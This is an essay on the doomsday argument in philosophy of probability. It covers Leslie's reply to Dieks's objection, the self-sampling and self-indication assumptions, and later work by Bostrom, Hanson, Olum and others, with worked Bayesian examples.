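# John Leslie's "Doomsday Revisited" and Dennis Dieks's Objection to the Doomsday Argument

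## The doomsday argument and Dieks's objection

The doomsday argument is a probabilistic argument about how long humanity will last. It starts from birth rank, a person's place in the order of all human births. Roughly 60 billion people have lived so far. A rank of about 60 billion would be fairly ordinary if humanity died out within the next century or two, but it would fall in the first tiny fraction of all births if humanity lasted for many thousands of years or spread through the galaxy. Defenders of the argument hold that this difference should raise our estimate of the chance that humanity ends soon.

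The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the doomsday argument in the early 1980s and explored it in a 1983 lecture, but the printed version only hints at it. The philosopher John Leslie and the physicist Holger Nielsen brought it into print in 1989, as Leslie recounts in *Anthropic Prediction*. Three years later Dennis Dieks, a philosopher of physics, published an objection, *Doomsday—Or: The Dangers of Statistics*, in *The Philosophical Quarterly*. Dieks pointed out that a longer-lasting humanity also offers more chances of being born into it, which counters the argument's shift toward early extinction. Leslie's answer, *Doomsday Revisited* (1992), begins on the next page of the same issue.

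### Names in a hat

Leslie explains the reasoning with a draw from a hat. You know that your name is in the hat, but not how many other names are. You think there is a 2% chance that the hat holds ten names and a 98% chance that it holds a thousand. Your name is then among the first three drawn. How probable is it now that the hat held only ten names?

Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer. A hypothesis's probability is called its prior before you take the evidence into account and its posterior afterwards. To find the posterior, you multiply each hypothesis's prior by the chance of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then divide the result for the hypothesis that interests you by the sum of the results for all of them.

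- Ten names: 0.02 × 3/10 = 0.006
- A thousand names: 0.98 × 3/1000 = 0.00294
- Sum: 0.00894
- Posterior probability of ten names: 0.006 / 0.00894 ≈ 0.67

So the probability that the hat holds only ten names rises from 2% to about 67%. An early draw is a hundred times more probable with ten names than with a thousand, which outweighs the prior odds of 49 to 1 against there being only ten.

One objection is that three names had to come out first in any case. Leslie grants that some names must win however full the hat is, but argues that when yours is one of them, you have reason to suspect that few remain. A related objection is that every particular number is improbable, so no particular number can prove much. Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, answers it with two urns, one holding balls numbered one to ten and the other balls numbered one to a million. You pick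 an urn without knowing which it is and draw ball number 7. That draw is unlikely either way, but it is a hundred thousand times more likely from the small urn, and the update under Bayes's rule depends only on this ratio. Starting from even odds, the probability that you picked the small urn rises to 99.999%.

### From the hat to humanity

Leslie's figures for the human race have the same form. Suppose the race either ends by 2100 or lasts for many more centuries. Before you consider your own position in history, you put the chance of the early end at 1%. Leslie, writing in the 1990s, supposes that a human has a 10% chance of living in that decade if the race is short-lived and a 0.1% chance if it is long-lived. He thinks the 0.1% could be far too high.

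- Short-lived race: 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001
- Long-lived race: 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099
- Sum: 0.00199
- Posterior probability of a short-lived race: 0.001 / 0.00199 ≈ 0.503

The rise from 1% to just over 50% is an instance of the doomsday shift: the increase in the probability of a short-lived humanity that results from using birth rank as evidence. (The decade of your life stands in for your rank here. Bostrom notes that the calculation comes out the same with an exact rank or with a range that contains it.)

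The calculation rests on an assumption about how you may regard yourself, because you were not actually selected at random. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, named it the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class. The reference class is the set of beings from which you treat yourself as a random draw, and it contains only beings who exist at some time, past, present or future. The calculation uses SSA at only one step, to set the chance of having any one birth rank equal to one divided by the number of observers who would exist if the hypothesis were true.

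In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, the physicist Ken Olum (2000) shows how strong the effect can be. He compares the hypothesis that 200 billion humans will ever live with the hypothesis that 200 trillion will. A birth rank of about 60 billion is possible under both, but a thousand times more probable under the first. Anyone whose prior for the smaller total is well above one in a thousand therefore ends up nearly certain of it.

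Leslie acknowledged that humanity may differ from the hat in one respect. After someone draws three names, the hat still holds a definite number, but if the universe is radically indeterministic, there may as yet be no fact about how many humans are still to come. Leslie gave three answers. First, some physicists still think the world is deterministic. Second, even if it isn't, chance events at the level of physics may have little bearing on whether humanity survives, for example, a pollution crisis. Third, anyone who calls it "highly probable" that the race will last for many thousands of years is already saying that indeterministic factors are unlikely to prevent it, so the argument can at least count against that degree of confidence. The third answer is the most useful to Leslie because it holds whatever physics turns out to be true, though it supports a weaker conclusion than the one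 in the worked example.

### Where the prior comes from

The 1% in Leslie's example is a prior probability that has to come from ordinary estimates of dangers such as war, disease and a ruined climate, and the result depends on it. With the same 10% and 0.1%, a prior of one in a thousand becomes a posterior of about 9%, and a prior of one in a million becomes roughly one in ten thousand. Leslie was firm about this, and suspected that Nielsen's presentation was flawed because Nielsen had missed it. Carter wrote to Leslie that the Bayesian version correctly represented Carter's own reasoning.

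So the argument revises a prior but does not supply one. Someone who accepts it can consistently think that humanity will probably last a very long time, provided they also think the risk of early extinction is greater than it seemed before they considered birth rank.

Dieks made a point in 1992 that bears on this choice of prior. Bostrom, in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, credits him with an early form of an objection that Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver published in 1998. The objection is that the result depends on how many hypotheses about the total population you consider. In Korb and Oliver's version, you give equal prior probability to every possible total up to some maximum. If you raise the maximum, the expected number of humans rises too, even after the doomsday shift, so you can apparently make the predicted end as late as you like.

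Bostrom answers that the same trick would defeat any forecast of human survival, including those that don't use birth rank. Someone frightened by the Cuban missile crisis could have found comfort just by adding hypotheses to a list. The prior must come from an empirical assessment of the threats, and people who reject the doomsday argument need such a prior as much as those who accept it.

The shift also occurs in Korb and Oliver's own example, where you are the 60 billionth human and the total may be anything up to 2,048 billion. Counting birth rank as evidence lowers the expected total to 562 billion. Bostrom gives the earlier expectation as 994 billion and the fall as over 43%, but the midpoint between 60 billion and 2,048 billion is 1,054 billion, so the fall is nearer 47%, which slightly strengthens his case. His answer seems right. The number of hypotheses affects the size of the shift,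 and a careless choice of prior can make any conclusion look safe, but neither is a reason to ignore birth rank.

### More people, more chances to exist

Later writers took up Dieks's other objection. Olum names him as the first to discuss it, and Monton, in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, cites both the 1992 paper and a letter Dieks published in the *Mathematical Intelligencer* in 1993. Bostrom also believes that Dieks was first. But in an annotated bibliography, the Anthropic Preprint Archive's *The Doomsday Argument*, he adds that the original paper did not explain the idea very clearly and lacked the calculation showing that the two effects cancel exactly. The clearer version below therefore owes a good deal to later writers.

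Bostrom explains the idea in terms of "slots": a history with more observers in it has more places that you might have filled by being born. The fact that you exist is then itself a piece of evidence, and it favours the larger population. To allow for it, you multiply the prior of each hypothesis by the number of people who would exist if it were true. That multiplication is Dieks's correction. (Bostrom later called the principle behind it the self-indication assumption.)

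Leslie's own figures illustrate the effect. The population of the 1990s is the same on both hypotheses. If it makes up 10% of all humans in a short-lived race and 0.1% in a long-lived one, the long-lived race must contain 100 times as many people. The correction therefore multiplies the 99% for a long-lived race by 100 and leaves the 1% for a short-lived race unchanged, which raises the odds against a short-lived race from 99:1 to 9,900:1. The evidence that you live in the 1990s is 100 times more probable if the race is short-lived, so taking it into account brings the odds back to 99:1.

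| Step | Short-lived race | Long-lived race |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1% | 99% |
| Doomsday shift alone | 50.3% | 49.7% |
| Dieks's correction alone | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Correction, then shift | 1% | 99% |

The result holds for any numbers. If a hypothesis with prior *p* implies a total of *N* people, the correction multiplies *p* by *N*, and the chance of holding one particular birth rank is 1/*N*. The product is *p* again, for both the short-lived and the long-lived race. The same result follows without algebra. The two possible histories contain equally many places in the 1990s, so your occupying one of those places gives no reason to prefer either history.

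The correction makes no difference to the hat as Leslie describes it. He assigns his 2% and 98% to a hat that already has your name in it, so your name's presence cannot count as further evidence. If someone had instead filled the hat with names picked at random from a large city, your name would be 100 times more likely to be in it with a thousand names than with ten. With priors of 2% and 98% set before you learned that your name was included, the early draw would bring the probability of ten names back to 2%. Leslie and Dieks disagree about whether a human being's place in the human race is like that of a name already known to be in the hat or that of a name that might not have been included.

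### What the ordinary estimate already includes

The arithmetic is undisputed. The difficulty is deciding whether the 1% is the probability you should hold before or after counting your birth rank as evidence.

In a thought experiment that Bostrom takes from Leslie, you sit in an isolation chamber and have forgotten your birth rank. You are considering two hypotheses, that few people will ever have lived and that many will. If you learned that your rank was higher than the smaller total, you would know that the larger total was correct. Learning that your rank is low enough to fit both hypotheses must therefore raise the probability of the smaller total, since otherwise the evidence could only lower it. The posterior probability of the smaller total equals its prior divided by the chance of such a low rank, and that chance is less than one.

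Even someone who accepts Dieks's correction should think the short-lived race more probable after learning the date. The correction lowers the starting probability. On Leslie's view, the person in the chamber should give the short-lived race a probability of 1% before learning the date and 50% after. With the correction, the probability should start at about 0.01% and rise to 1%.

In his later work Dieks argued for the second description without appealing to the number of chances to be born. Dieks (2001), in *The Probability of Doom*, called the doomsday argument "formally valid, but ineffective" because it relates posterior probabilities to prior ones without determining the value of either. Dieks (2005), in *Reasoning About the Future*, added that ordinary probability judgements already reflect our place in history. We rely on a scientific estimate of a future danger because we know that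 we live now, a certain time before it might strike. If we forgot the date, our degrees of belief should change drastically, and when we learned it again we would return to our original estimate. Dieks maintained that this reasoning does not require the self-indication assumption.

In a mailing-list exchange, the economist Robin Hanson said that Dieks did "a reasonable job" of working out what a person with amnesia should believe. Bostrom (1998) replied in *Re: Doomsday Example* that the calculation presupposes that finding yourself to be an observer indicates that there are many observers, and that most people had never held such a view. In the annotated bibliography, he calls Dieks "a closet supporter" of the self-indication assumption, though he says Dieks would vigorously deny this.

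Dieks is surely right that anyone who estimates the risk of nuclear war before 2100 does so knowing what year it is. But Bostrom had already answered a version of this point in 1996, when he wrote that what matters is whether you have taken a piece of evidence fully into account, not when you obtained it. A forecaster can know the date without ever having asked how probable that date would be in a short history and in a long one. To end at 1%, the person in the chamber has to start at one in ten thousand, and needs a reason for starting so low. Dieks's reason in 1992 was that a larger humanity gives each of us more chances to be born, and Leslie attacked that reason.

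## Leslie's reply in "Doomsday Revisited"

Leslie's first point in *Doomsday Revisited* is about what a chance to be born could be a chance for. He wrote that Dieks would be "very obviously wrong" if he had said only that more observers mean more opportunities of being an observer instead of, say, an unconscious collection of atoms. Atoms observe nothing, so they have no place in a calculation of what observers should expect to observe. Hanson copied the passage into a mailing-list message on 24 August 1998, the day Berkeley's philosophy library reopened for the autumn and he could read the exchange.

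Leslie put the point conditionally, because it rules out only one way of understanding "more chances to exist", and Dieks may have meant another. The point fits Carter's anthropic principle, which Leslie preferred to state as the tautology that every observer lives at a time and place where observers can live. No rock ever discovers that it lacks consciousness, so finding yourself conscious is not evidence for a world crowded with minds. It only looks surprising, and looks like such evidence, if you count rocks among the things you might have been. Similarly, a telephone survey that asks people whether they own a telephone cannot measure how common telephones are, because everyone who answers will say yes.

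### Lottery tickets and souls

Leslie gave a fuller answer the same year in "Time and the Anthropic Principle", published in *Mind*. Kopf, Krtouš and Page quote it in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (1994). The three physicists had worked out Dieks's correction independently before they found that Leslie had already considered it and was unconvinced.

Leslie replied that birth is not like an ordinary lottery. The players in a lottery exist in the same numbers whether or not they get tickets, so holding a ticket can suggest that the organisers gave out many. Leslie said it would be wrong to picture ourselves as former "immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming embodied", whose chances would have been better the more bodies there were to be.

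For example, suppose a million people stand in a square, and the organisers throw either 1,000 or 100,000 tickets into the crowd, with equal probability and at most one ticket per person. You catch one. Your chance of doing so was 0.1% in the first case and 10% in the second, so Leslie accepts that you should now favour the larger number by 100 to 1.

Without the crowd, the organisers decide on a number of tickets and then create exactly that many people, each with a ticket. Everyone who exists has a ticket whichever number the organisers chose, so having one leaves the odds even.

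Leslie's complaint depends on whether there are equally many candidates on both hypotheses. If there are *C* candidates and *N* places, a candidate's chance of getting a place is *N*/*C*. When *C* is the same on both hypotheses, it cancels whatever its size, leaving only the ratio of the two values of *N*, which is Dieks's correction. If the only candidates are the people who actually come to exist, *C* equals *N*, the chance is 1 on both hypotheses, and there is nothing to correct. In Leslie's example of the human race, the 99% for a long-lived race is then not multiplied by 100, so nothing offsets the doomsday shift.

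In 1996 Bostrom described a case in which the crowd does exist. Experimenters anaesthetise 303 people and carry them into four buildings of a hundred floors each. Three buildings get one person on every floor, and the fourth gets one person on each of its lowest three floors. The experimenters then roll a four-sided die to select one building, and everybody in it wakes up.

- Before anyone wakes, the chance that the die will pick a full building is 75%.
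- If you wake, you should raise this to 300/303, or about 99%, because 300 of the 303 sleepers were in full buildings and all had the same chance of waking.
- If you then find that you are on the second floor, you should go back to 75%.
- If you had ignored the fact that you woke and started from 75%, the second floor would have taken you down to 8%.

In this case the cancellation is clearly correct. Bostrom meant the sleepers to stand for possible people and the waking ones for people who actually exist. Leslie's objection applies to this comparison, because a sleeper already exists before the die is rolled and a merely possible person does not. Bostrom himself later rejected the case as a model of humanity, because the experiment would take place among billions of people who exist however the die lands.

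Leslie's argument seems to me strong against anyone who justifies the correction by picturing a queue of candidates. It is weaker against someone who adopts the multiplication as a rule for setting probabilities and makes no claim about where we were before birth. Some critics did accept the picture. The bibliography in the Anthropic Preprint Archive describes a 1999 paper by Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock as relying on a "disembodied souls approach". Kopf and colleagues treated the choice of starting probability as a separate problem.

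### What you should believe in the chamber

The two sides disagree only about what a person in the amnesia chamber should believe before learning their birth rank. That person knows that they exist. Leslie holds that this is no evidence about how many other people there are, so the person can keep the ordinary estimate of how long humanity will last. A defender of Dieks's correction thinks it is evidence, and that the person should already have shifted the estimate toward a long-lived humanity.

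Hanson (1998) identified the same point of dispute in *Doomsday Closing Argument*. He agreed that the person must become more pessimistic on learning the date, but denied that the person should use "standard prior probabilities" in the chamber. He said that we normally form them without assuming that humanity lasted long enough for us to be born.

*Critiquing the Doomsday Argument* (Hanson 1998) shows how much this matters with an example. Suppose the human population grows exponentially until it suddenly ends, and we measure its final size by the number of zeros, so that ten zeros means ten billion people. Before looking at the evidence, you think every value from 0 to 20 is equally likely. Today's population is about ten billion, which rules out everything below ten. If you simply discard those values, the rest remain equally likely. Their middle value is 15, so you would expect the population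 to grow 100,000-fold before the end.

Suppose instead that you hold the same even spread of probabilities inside the chamber, and then learn that the population is ten billion. If the population ends with 20 zeros, hardly anyone lives at such an early stage, so the large values lose almost all their probability. The middle value becomes about 10.3, meaning the population only doubles. Hanson answers that being alive with amnesia should have put most of your probability near 20 zeros instead of spreading it evenly. Learning today's population would then restore the even spread between ten and 20.

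He defends that starting point with the example of a musician who wakes up hung over in a hotel room and remembers only being on tour. A quarter of musicians have lasting careers, and each of them spends three times as many days in hotels as a one-hit wonder. Half of all hotel days therefore belong to musicians with lasting careers, so the musician should put the chance of a lasting career at 50%. Hanson summarized this reasoning as "Amnesia implies optimism" (spelling corrected).

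The arithmetic is right, but Leslie could accept it without changing his position. Both kinds of musician actually exist in the hotel, whereas the person in the chamber is comparing two histories, only one of which will ever happen. Applying the musician's reasoning to the person in the chamber assumes that people in the history that never happens count in the same way as the other musicians in the hotel, which Leslie denies.

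Hanson also doubted that the chamber was worth much as a test. He argued that amnesia might itself be informative, since traumatic events can cause it, and he found it hard to believe that anyone could make him forget so much that he couldn't tell whether he was a Martian living in 2200. Bostrom replied with a more modest case, in which you forget the hour of your birth, which is easily done, spread your belief over the possible hours and then learn the right one. If this doesn't bring you back to the beliefs you started with, you have failed to take something into account. He conceded that the test gradually breaks down as you imagine forgetting more, and connected this with the problem of choosing a reference class. Hanson answered that nobody had shown him that the beliefs before and after fail to match.

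### Hanson's rock

Hanson also attacked Leslie's first point directly. He argued that observers have no special role in physics, so we should not give them one in our initial list of possibilities. The matter in a human being could have made up a monkey or a rock, and in that sense "I could have been a rock".

To show what follows, he described four miniature universes in his essay of 27 August, *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument*. Each has four positions in space and five moments in time, making 20 places that can each hold dead rock, a monkey, a human or a posthuman. The four universes start out equally probable. You know that you are a human at the third moment, and exactly one place in each of three universes fits that description. How probable each universe is, given what you know, depends on how you divide its starting probability among the things you could have been.

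| Universe | Humans and posthumans | Probability of your place if you could only have been one of them | Probability of your place if you could have been anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans never evolve | 0 | none | none |
| Humans evolve and quickly die out | 1 | 1/4 | 1/80 |
| Humans displace other life, then die out | 3 | 1/12 | 1/80 |
| Humans become spacefaring posthumans | 7 | 1/28 | 1/80 |

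If you could only have been a human or a posthuman, the probability of quick extinction is 68%. (Hanson printed 72%, but his own fractions give 68%.) If you could have been the contents of any place, including rocks, the probability is one third. Ruling out the universe without humans and leaving the other three equally probable gives the same answer.

Hanson's figures also show how sensitive the first method is to the choice of reference class. The probability of quick extinction is 60% if you treat yourself as a random draw from humans alone, but 32% if the class includes monkeys, humans and posthumans.

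Hanson's rocks fill the role that Leslie said only souls could fill. Every universe has the same 20 places, so the number of candidates stays constant while the number of people varies, as in the lottery. Hanson also turned the complaint against the doomsday argument, whose starting probabilities he found hard to make sense of without imagining that "souls wait for God to choose their bodies". After all, someone who reasons as if they were drawn at random from all humans also seems to suppose that they might have been a different one.

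Bostrom had already answered the idea of the rock on 24 August, within hours of Hanson's first message about it and before the essay appeared. He said that Leslie's remark concerned what observers should expect to observe and implied nothing about what the universe should contain. If humans had never evolved, there would have been no Robin Hanson anywhere, and no rock would have been Robin Hanson. Bostrom imagined a world that contains only an apple and a pear. Hanson's method requires a fact about whether Hanson is the apple and Bostrom the pear, or the other way round, although the two arrangements are identical. Bostrom called the idea that you might have been somebody else shorthand, meaning only that you could forget certain facts about yourself and then ask how probable it is that you live in one place or another.

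I find the example of the apple and the pear decisive against Hanson's example of the rock, at least as he described it. Hanson's method has other difficulties, two of which he listed himself. It seems to turn any chance of a universe with infinitely many humans into a certainty that we live in one, and it is unclear what to do when the universes have different numbers of places. But Bostrom also conceded that Hanson could restrict the reference class to observers, keep the self-indication assumption and still cancel the doomsday argument. So Leslie's first point can be entirely right about atoms without undermining this correction, which only the remark about souls challenges.

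### Estimates made by people who know the date

Dieks's later papers defend the ordinary estimate without mentioning chances to be born. He argued in 2001, and again in a 2007 *Synthese* article, that people who estimate the risk of extinction already rely on knowing that they live now. This is a better argument than one Leslie had rejected years before, that we know we live in the 1990s and would be just as certain of it whatever we thought about the future. Leslie could answer that earlier argument by saying that a fact can be evidence even when we are certain of it, but Dieks's argument is about what justifies the 1%.

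Suppose astronomers have tracked an asteroid's orbit and give it a 1% chance of striking in 2090 and ending the human race. You use that figure because you know that 2090 has not yet come. If you forgot the date, you would have to allow that 2090 might have passed and the asteroid missed, and on Dieks's view you should become much more confident of a miss. When you learned that it is still the 2020s, you would return to 1%.

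The calculation can run backwards from there, starting with odds of 99 to 1 against a short-lived race for a person who knows the date. Leslie himself says that the date is 100 times more probable if the race is short-lived, so without that evidence, the odds for someone who has forgotten the date must be 9,900 to 1. Dieks's correction gives the same odds, but this derivation doesn't refer to a person who might have failed to exist.

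Dieks supports this with the problem of Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of the first awakening. "Halfers" say that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of a half, and "thirders" say a third. If she then learns that it is Monday, the halfer's probability of heads rises to two thirds, while the thirder's rises to a half, the ordinary probability for a fair coin.

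A single awakening corresponds to a short-lived humanity, and Monday corresponds to an early birth rank. Dieks concludes that thirders should consider the doomsday argument ineffective and that halfers should agree that doom is imminent, although he thinks halfers are wrong.

The Sleeping Beauty case helps Dieks because Beauty is one person who exists on Sunday, before the coin lands, and will wake at least once whatever happens. A thirder can therefore lower the probability of heads without imagining an unborn soul with a better chance of being born if the coin lands tails. But the Tuesday awakening would happen to someone who exists anyway, whereas the extra people in a long-lived humanity would not otherwise exist, so Leslie could be a thirder about Beauty and still refuse to apply the result to the human race.

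Dieks's later argument escapes the complaint about souls. Bostrom's charge that it depends on the self-indication assumption is harder to answer, because the argument gives the person in the chamber exactly the probabilities that the assumption would. Bostrom added that if people had always reasoned that way, they would have concluded by reasoning alone that the universe is infinite, unless they thought an infinite universe impossible. Dieks can reply that he derives the probabilities in the chamber from the estimate outside it, and that experience is the only basis for that estimate. Whether this is enough depends on whether the 1% is the probability for someone who has taken the date fully into account. I think it is in the asteroid case, since the astronomers' evidence is about a particular orbit at a particular time, and the number of people who might live after 2090 has no bearing on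 it.

Leslie would probably resist even there if the orbit is already settled and the 1% merely measures the astronomers' ignorance. The number of future people is then as definite as the number of names left in a hat. The limit he accepts on the argument applies when nothing has yet settled the outcome. In *Anthropic Prediction* he wrote of "the determinism needed for the argument to run really smoothly", while insisting that determinism would not make efforts to reduce the risks futile. In *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument* (2008), he used this limit to defend the hope of an endless afterlife. The doomsday argument seemed to threaten that hope, since it counts against our being extremely early in a long series of experiences. One way out, he suggested, is that such arguments may be unable to support a strongly pessimistic conclusion in a non-deterministic world.

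When extinction depends on a genuinely open chance, Leslie comes close to Dieks's view, which Dieks applies to every extinction risk, that the ordinary estimate may stand. But Leslie's reason is different, and it does not help someone who thinks that the future is already fixed and that they would have been more likely to be born into a larger humanity.

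## Two populations that both exist

Bostrom credits Kopf and colleagues with the first proof that Dieks's correction cancels the doomsday shift exactly. The proof covers every possible total, not just the two compared in the calculation with Leslie's figures. It depends on separating two probabilities that are easy to confuse. Let N be the number of people who ever live in a human history, and N₀ your birth rank.

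- P₀(N) is the probability that a history contains N people, whether or not you are one of them.
- P(N) is the probability that you are in a history of N people.

The three physicists consider P₀(N) more basic, because a theory of how human histories unfold would give it directly. P(N) also takes your own existence into account.

They first assume that you are equally likely to occupy any position in a history. In a history of N people, the chance of having birth rank N₀ is then 1/N if N is at least N₀, and zero otherwise. They admit that this is a simplification, since anyone who can read their paper in English is unlikely to be the first human. With this assumption alone, Bayes's rule divides each P(N) by N, which produces the doomsday shift toward small totals.

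Their second assumption is Dieks's correction, that P(N) is proportional to N·P₀(N). They base it on the idea that if two histories are equally probable, you are equally likely to be any of the people in either of them. They then derive the result in three steps.

1. P(N) = N·P₀(N)/E₀. Here E₀ is the expected number of people in a history, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.
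2. Multiplying by 1/N gives the probability that the history has N people and that you are number N₀. The two Ns cancel, leaving P₀(N)/E₀ for every N that is at least N₀.
3. To find the probability of N given your rank, divide this by its sum over all totals that are at least N₀. E₀ then cancels too, and P(N|N₀) = P₀(N|N ≥ N₀).

Your birth rank therefore rules out every history too short to include you and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. The same result follows from the weaker assumption that the length of a history (N) and your position in it (N₀) are independent except that N₀ cannot exceed N. Kopf and colleagues doubted even this assumption, because someone who knows about nuclear weapons probably has a birth rank near 100 billion, and the weapons make a much longer history less likely.

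They also worked out when the doomsday argument makes a practical difference to someone who starts from P(N). Suppose P(N) falls by the same proportion each time the total doubles. If it falls to less than a quarter of its previous value, you should expect an early end even without the argument. If it falls to more than a half, the expected total remains far above your birth rank even with the argument. Between these limits, you would conclude that the end is probably near only if you used the doomsday argument.

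### Two roads

Kopf and colleagues illustrate the proof with two roads that run north to south, one with far fewer houses than the other. Suppose the short road has ten houses and the long road a thousand. If you choose a road at random, each has a probability of a half. If you choose a house at random from all 1,010, the probability that it is on the short road is about 1%.

Now you learn that the randomly chosen house is the seventh from the north end. The chance of this is 1/10 on the short road and 1/1000 on the long one.

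- Short road: 10/1010 × 1/10 = 1/1010
- Long road: 1000/1010 × 1/1000 = 1/1010

The two roads are now equally probable, because each has exactly one seventh house. On this view, the doomsday argument goes wrong by starting with a probability of 1/2 for each road, which is correct for a random choice of road, and then applying the 1/10 and 1/1000 that belong to a random choice of house. That would make the short road about 99% probable.

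But both roads exist, whereas there may be only one human history. Suppose a builder picks one of the two plans at random and builds only that road, and you then choose a house at random from those standing. If yours is the seventh from the north end, the probability that it is on the short road is about 99%. Starting from a half is no longer a mistake, because the builder chose a road before you chose a house. The odds would be even again only if you chose from all 1,010 houses on the plans, including those that nobody built.

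Leslie denies that the human case involves any such choice, because there was no crowd of souls waiting for bodies. So the roads example shows what the second assumption means, but gives no reason to apply it to possible histories when only one of them will happen.

Kopf and colleagues called the doomsday argument "unnecessary" for anyone who starts from P₀(N), but said that they could not claim to have proved it "absolutely wrong", because anyone who starts from P(N) still needs it. They left Leslie's objection about souls unanswered, treating it as a question about which of the two probabilities to start from, and said that one of them might discuss it in a later paper. Leslie and Dieks disagree about this question, and the proof is valid whichever of them is right. Carter, Leslie and the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who had published his own version of the doomsday argument in 1993,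 all sent the physicists long replies, but neither side persuaded the other.

### Two human races in one universe

If both populations exist, you don't need to count people who might have existed. Olum describes a case on which he says that he, Leslie and Bostrom agree. God creates ten people in one set of numbered rooms and a thousand people in another. Before you look at your room number, you should think you are very probably in the larger set. If you find your number is ten or lower, you should think you are equally likely to be in either set.

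In 1994 Leslie considered a version with human beings, which he thought was an objection "particularly in need of countering". In this version, a gigantic universe contains two human races, one that ends in 2100 and one that lasts immensely longer. If equally many people live before 2100 in each race, someone who lives before 2100 is as likely to belong to one as to the other, so their early position isn't evidence that they belong to the short-lived one. Leslie answered that a human in such a universe could expect to live after 2100, in the long-lasting race. But we live before 2100, "which suggests that the scenario is wrong".

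Leslie gave no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose that in each race 100 billion people live before 2100, and that a long-lived race eventually contains 100 trillion. Suppose also that you start by giving three possible universes equal probability.

| Universe | Total people | Chance of living before 2100 | Probability once you know that you do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both races end in 2100 | 200 billion | 100% | 99.7% |
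| One ends and one lasts | 100.1 trillion | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Both last | 200 trillion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The probability that the actual universe is the one described in the objection falls from one third to 0.2%. The probability that your own race is long-lived also ends at about 0.2%, so the pessimistic conclusion returns even though you have counted both races.

Leslie's answer does not change the even odds within the scenario. It makes the scenario less probable than its rivals, so its strength depends on how good the evidence for the scenario is. It is a good answer to a critic who merely imagines a second human race. It would fail if you already knew that the universe contained one race of each kind, because that would rule out the other two rows of the table and the odds would stay even.

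Leslie applied the same kind of reasoning to extraterrestrials. He argued that if the universe will eventually contain many technological civilizations of about our size, we should not expect ours to be among the earliest 0.1%. Our failure to detect any others therefore suggests that there will only ever be a few, or that they usually destroy themselves before anyone can easily detect them. Leslie (2002) wrote in a newspaper article, *'Doom soon' scenarios*, that being the first of a million technologically advanced species in our region would make our position "altogether too extraordinary".

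### A million small and a million large civilizations

In his 2002 chapter on invalid objections, Bostrom considered a case in which you know how many civilizations of each kind there are. A million small civilizations contain 200 billion people each, and a million large ones contain 200 trillion each. You know that humanity is one of these civilizations but not which kind.

The calculation begins with an ordinary estimate of the danger. In *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking*, an earlier version of the same material, Bostrom reports that Leslie put the chance of extinction within 200 years at about 5%. The steps below use this as the probability that humanity is small.

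1. The prior odds are 5 to 95 that humanity is small.
2. You learn that you are human. A large civilization has a thousand times as many people as a small one, so you are a thousand times more likely to belong to this particular civilization if it is large. The odds become 5 to 95,000, and the probability that humanity is small falls to about 0.005%.
3. You learn that you are among the first 200 billion people in your civilization. This is certain if humanity is small and has a chance of one in a thousand if it is large. The odds return to 5 to 95.

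The second step has the same effect as Dieks's correction, but Bostrom needs only the self-sampling assumption to justify it, because everyone he counts actually exists. He can therefore accept this cancellation and still reject the self-indication assumption.

He generalized the example into a rule he called the no-outsider requirement. It requires anyone who reasons as if they were a random member of a reference class to include every being who belongs in that class. Someone who knew about the two million civilizations but treated themselves as a random human would break this rule and wrongly conclude that humanity was probably small.

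The requirement also explains why the doomsday argument does not apply to a single life. Korb and Oliver had objected that it did. If you count the minutes since you first learned that the argument might apply to your own lifespan, you are still in one of the earliest, so you should apparently expect to die before you finish reading their article. Bostrom mainly answered that the prior probability of dying in the next half hour is tiny. He also argued that the probability should not shift at all, because the moments of other people's lives are outsiders in this calculation, and we know roughly how long other people live.

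Bostrom notes that Leslie rejected the no-outsider requirement in his 1996 book, *The End of the World*, and suspects this came from Leslie's views about the reference class. If you may choose a class that contains only humans, aliens do not count as outsiders. However, this does not help with Leslie's own example of two human races, since both would belong to the class.

Olum finds it very strange that our prospects should depend on whether extraterrestrials exist in places that can never affect us. Bostrom replies that the distant observers affect only how confident we should be that a disaster will happen on Earth, not its physical chance, and that beliefs about distant places often bear on beliefs about nearby ones. This answers the objection that the observers would have a mysterious influence on us, but it means that two people with the same evidence about nuclear war could reasonably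 disagree about the risk because they disagree about aliens.

### When the proportions are unknown

In an earlier version, Bostrom said that the doomsday argument works as intended only if there are no outsiders. In the 2002 chapter, he claims more narrowly that the cancellation requires you to know what proportion of civilizations are small, which you can't learn merely by suspecting that other civilizations exist. If you don't know the proportion, your early birth rank is a reason to think that small civilizations are more common than you had supposed, and therefore that ours is more likely to be small.

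In *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds*, Gerig (2012) similarly criticized how Leslie and Olum had treated the case of many worlds. Olum had imagined God tossing a fair coin many times and creating either a small or a large group of people after each toss. He pointed out that the doomsday shift then disappears, because there will almost certainly be many groups of each kind. Gerig objected that such examples fix the chance of doom at one half before anyone has considered the evidence. He argued that people should instead ask whether the coin is biased, since nobody knows how often civilizations survive.

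In 2006 the philosopher Joshua Knobe and the physicists Ken Olum and Alexander Vilenkin had named the resulting argument "universal doomsday". Their paper, *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, starts from the theory of inflation, in which the early universe expanded extremely rapidly. They argue that this theory implies an infinite universe containing infinitely many civilizations, some short-lived and some long-lived. Our birth rank then gives us no information about our own civilization in particular, but it suggests that long-lived civilizations are rare everywhere.

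They illustrate the difference with asteroids. A particular asteroid on course for Earth threatens only us, so birth rank gives no reason to think its orbit more dangerous than astronomers calculate. But if solar systems generally form with more asteroids than we realise, civilizations everywhere have shorter lives, so birth rank makes this larger number of asteroids more probable. Someone who accepts the argument should therefore worry more about having underestimated the number of asteroids than about the orbit of any one of them.

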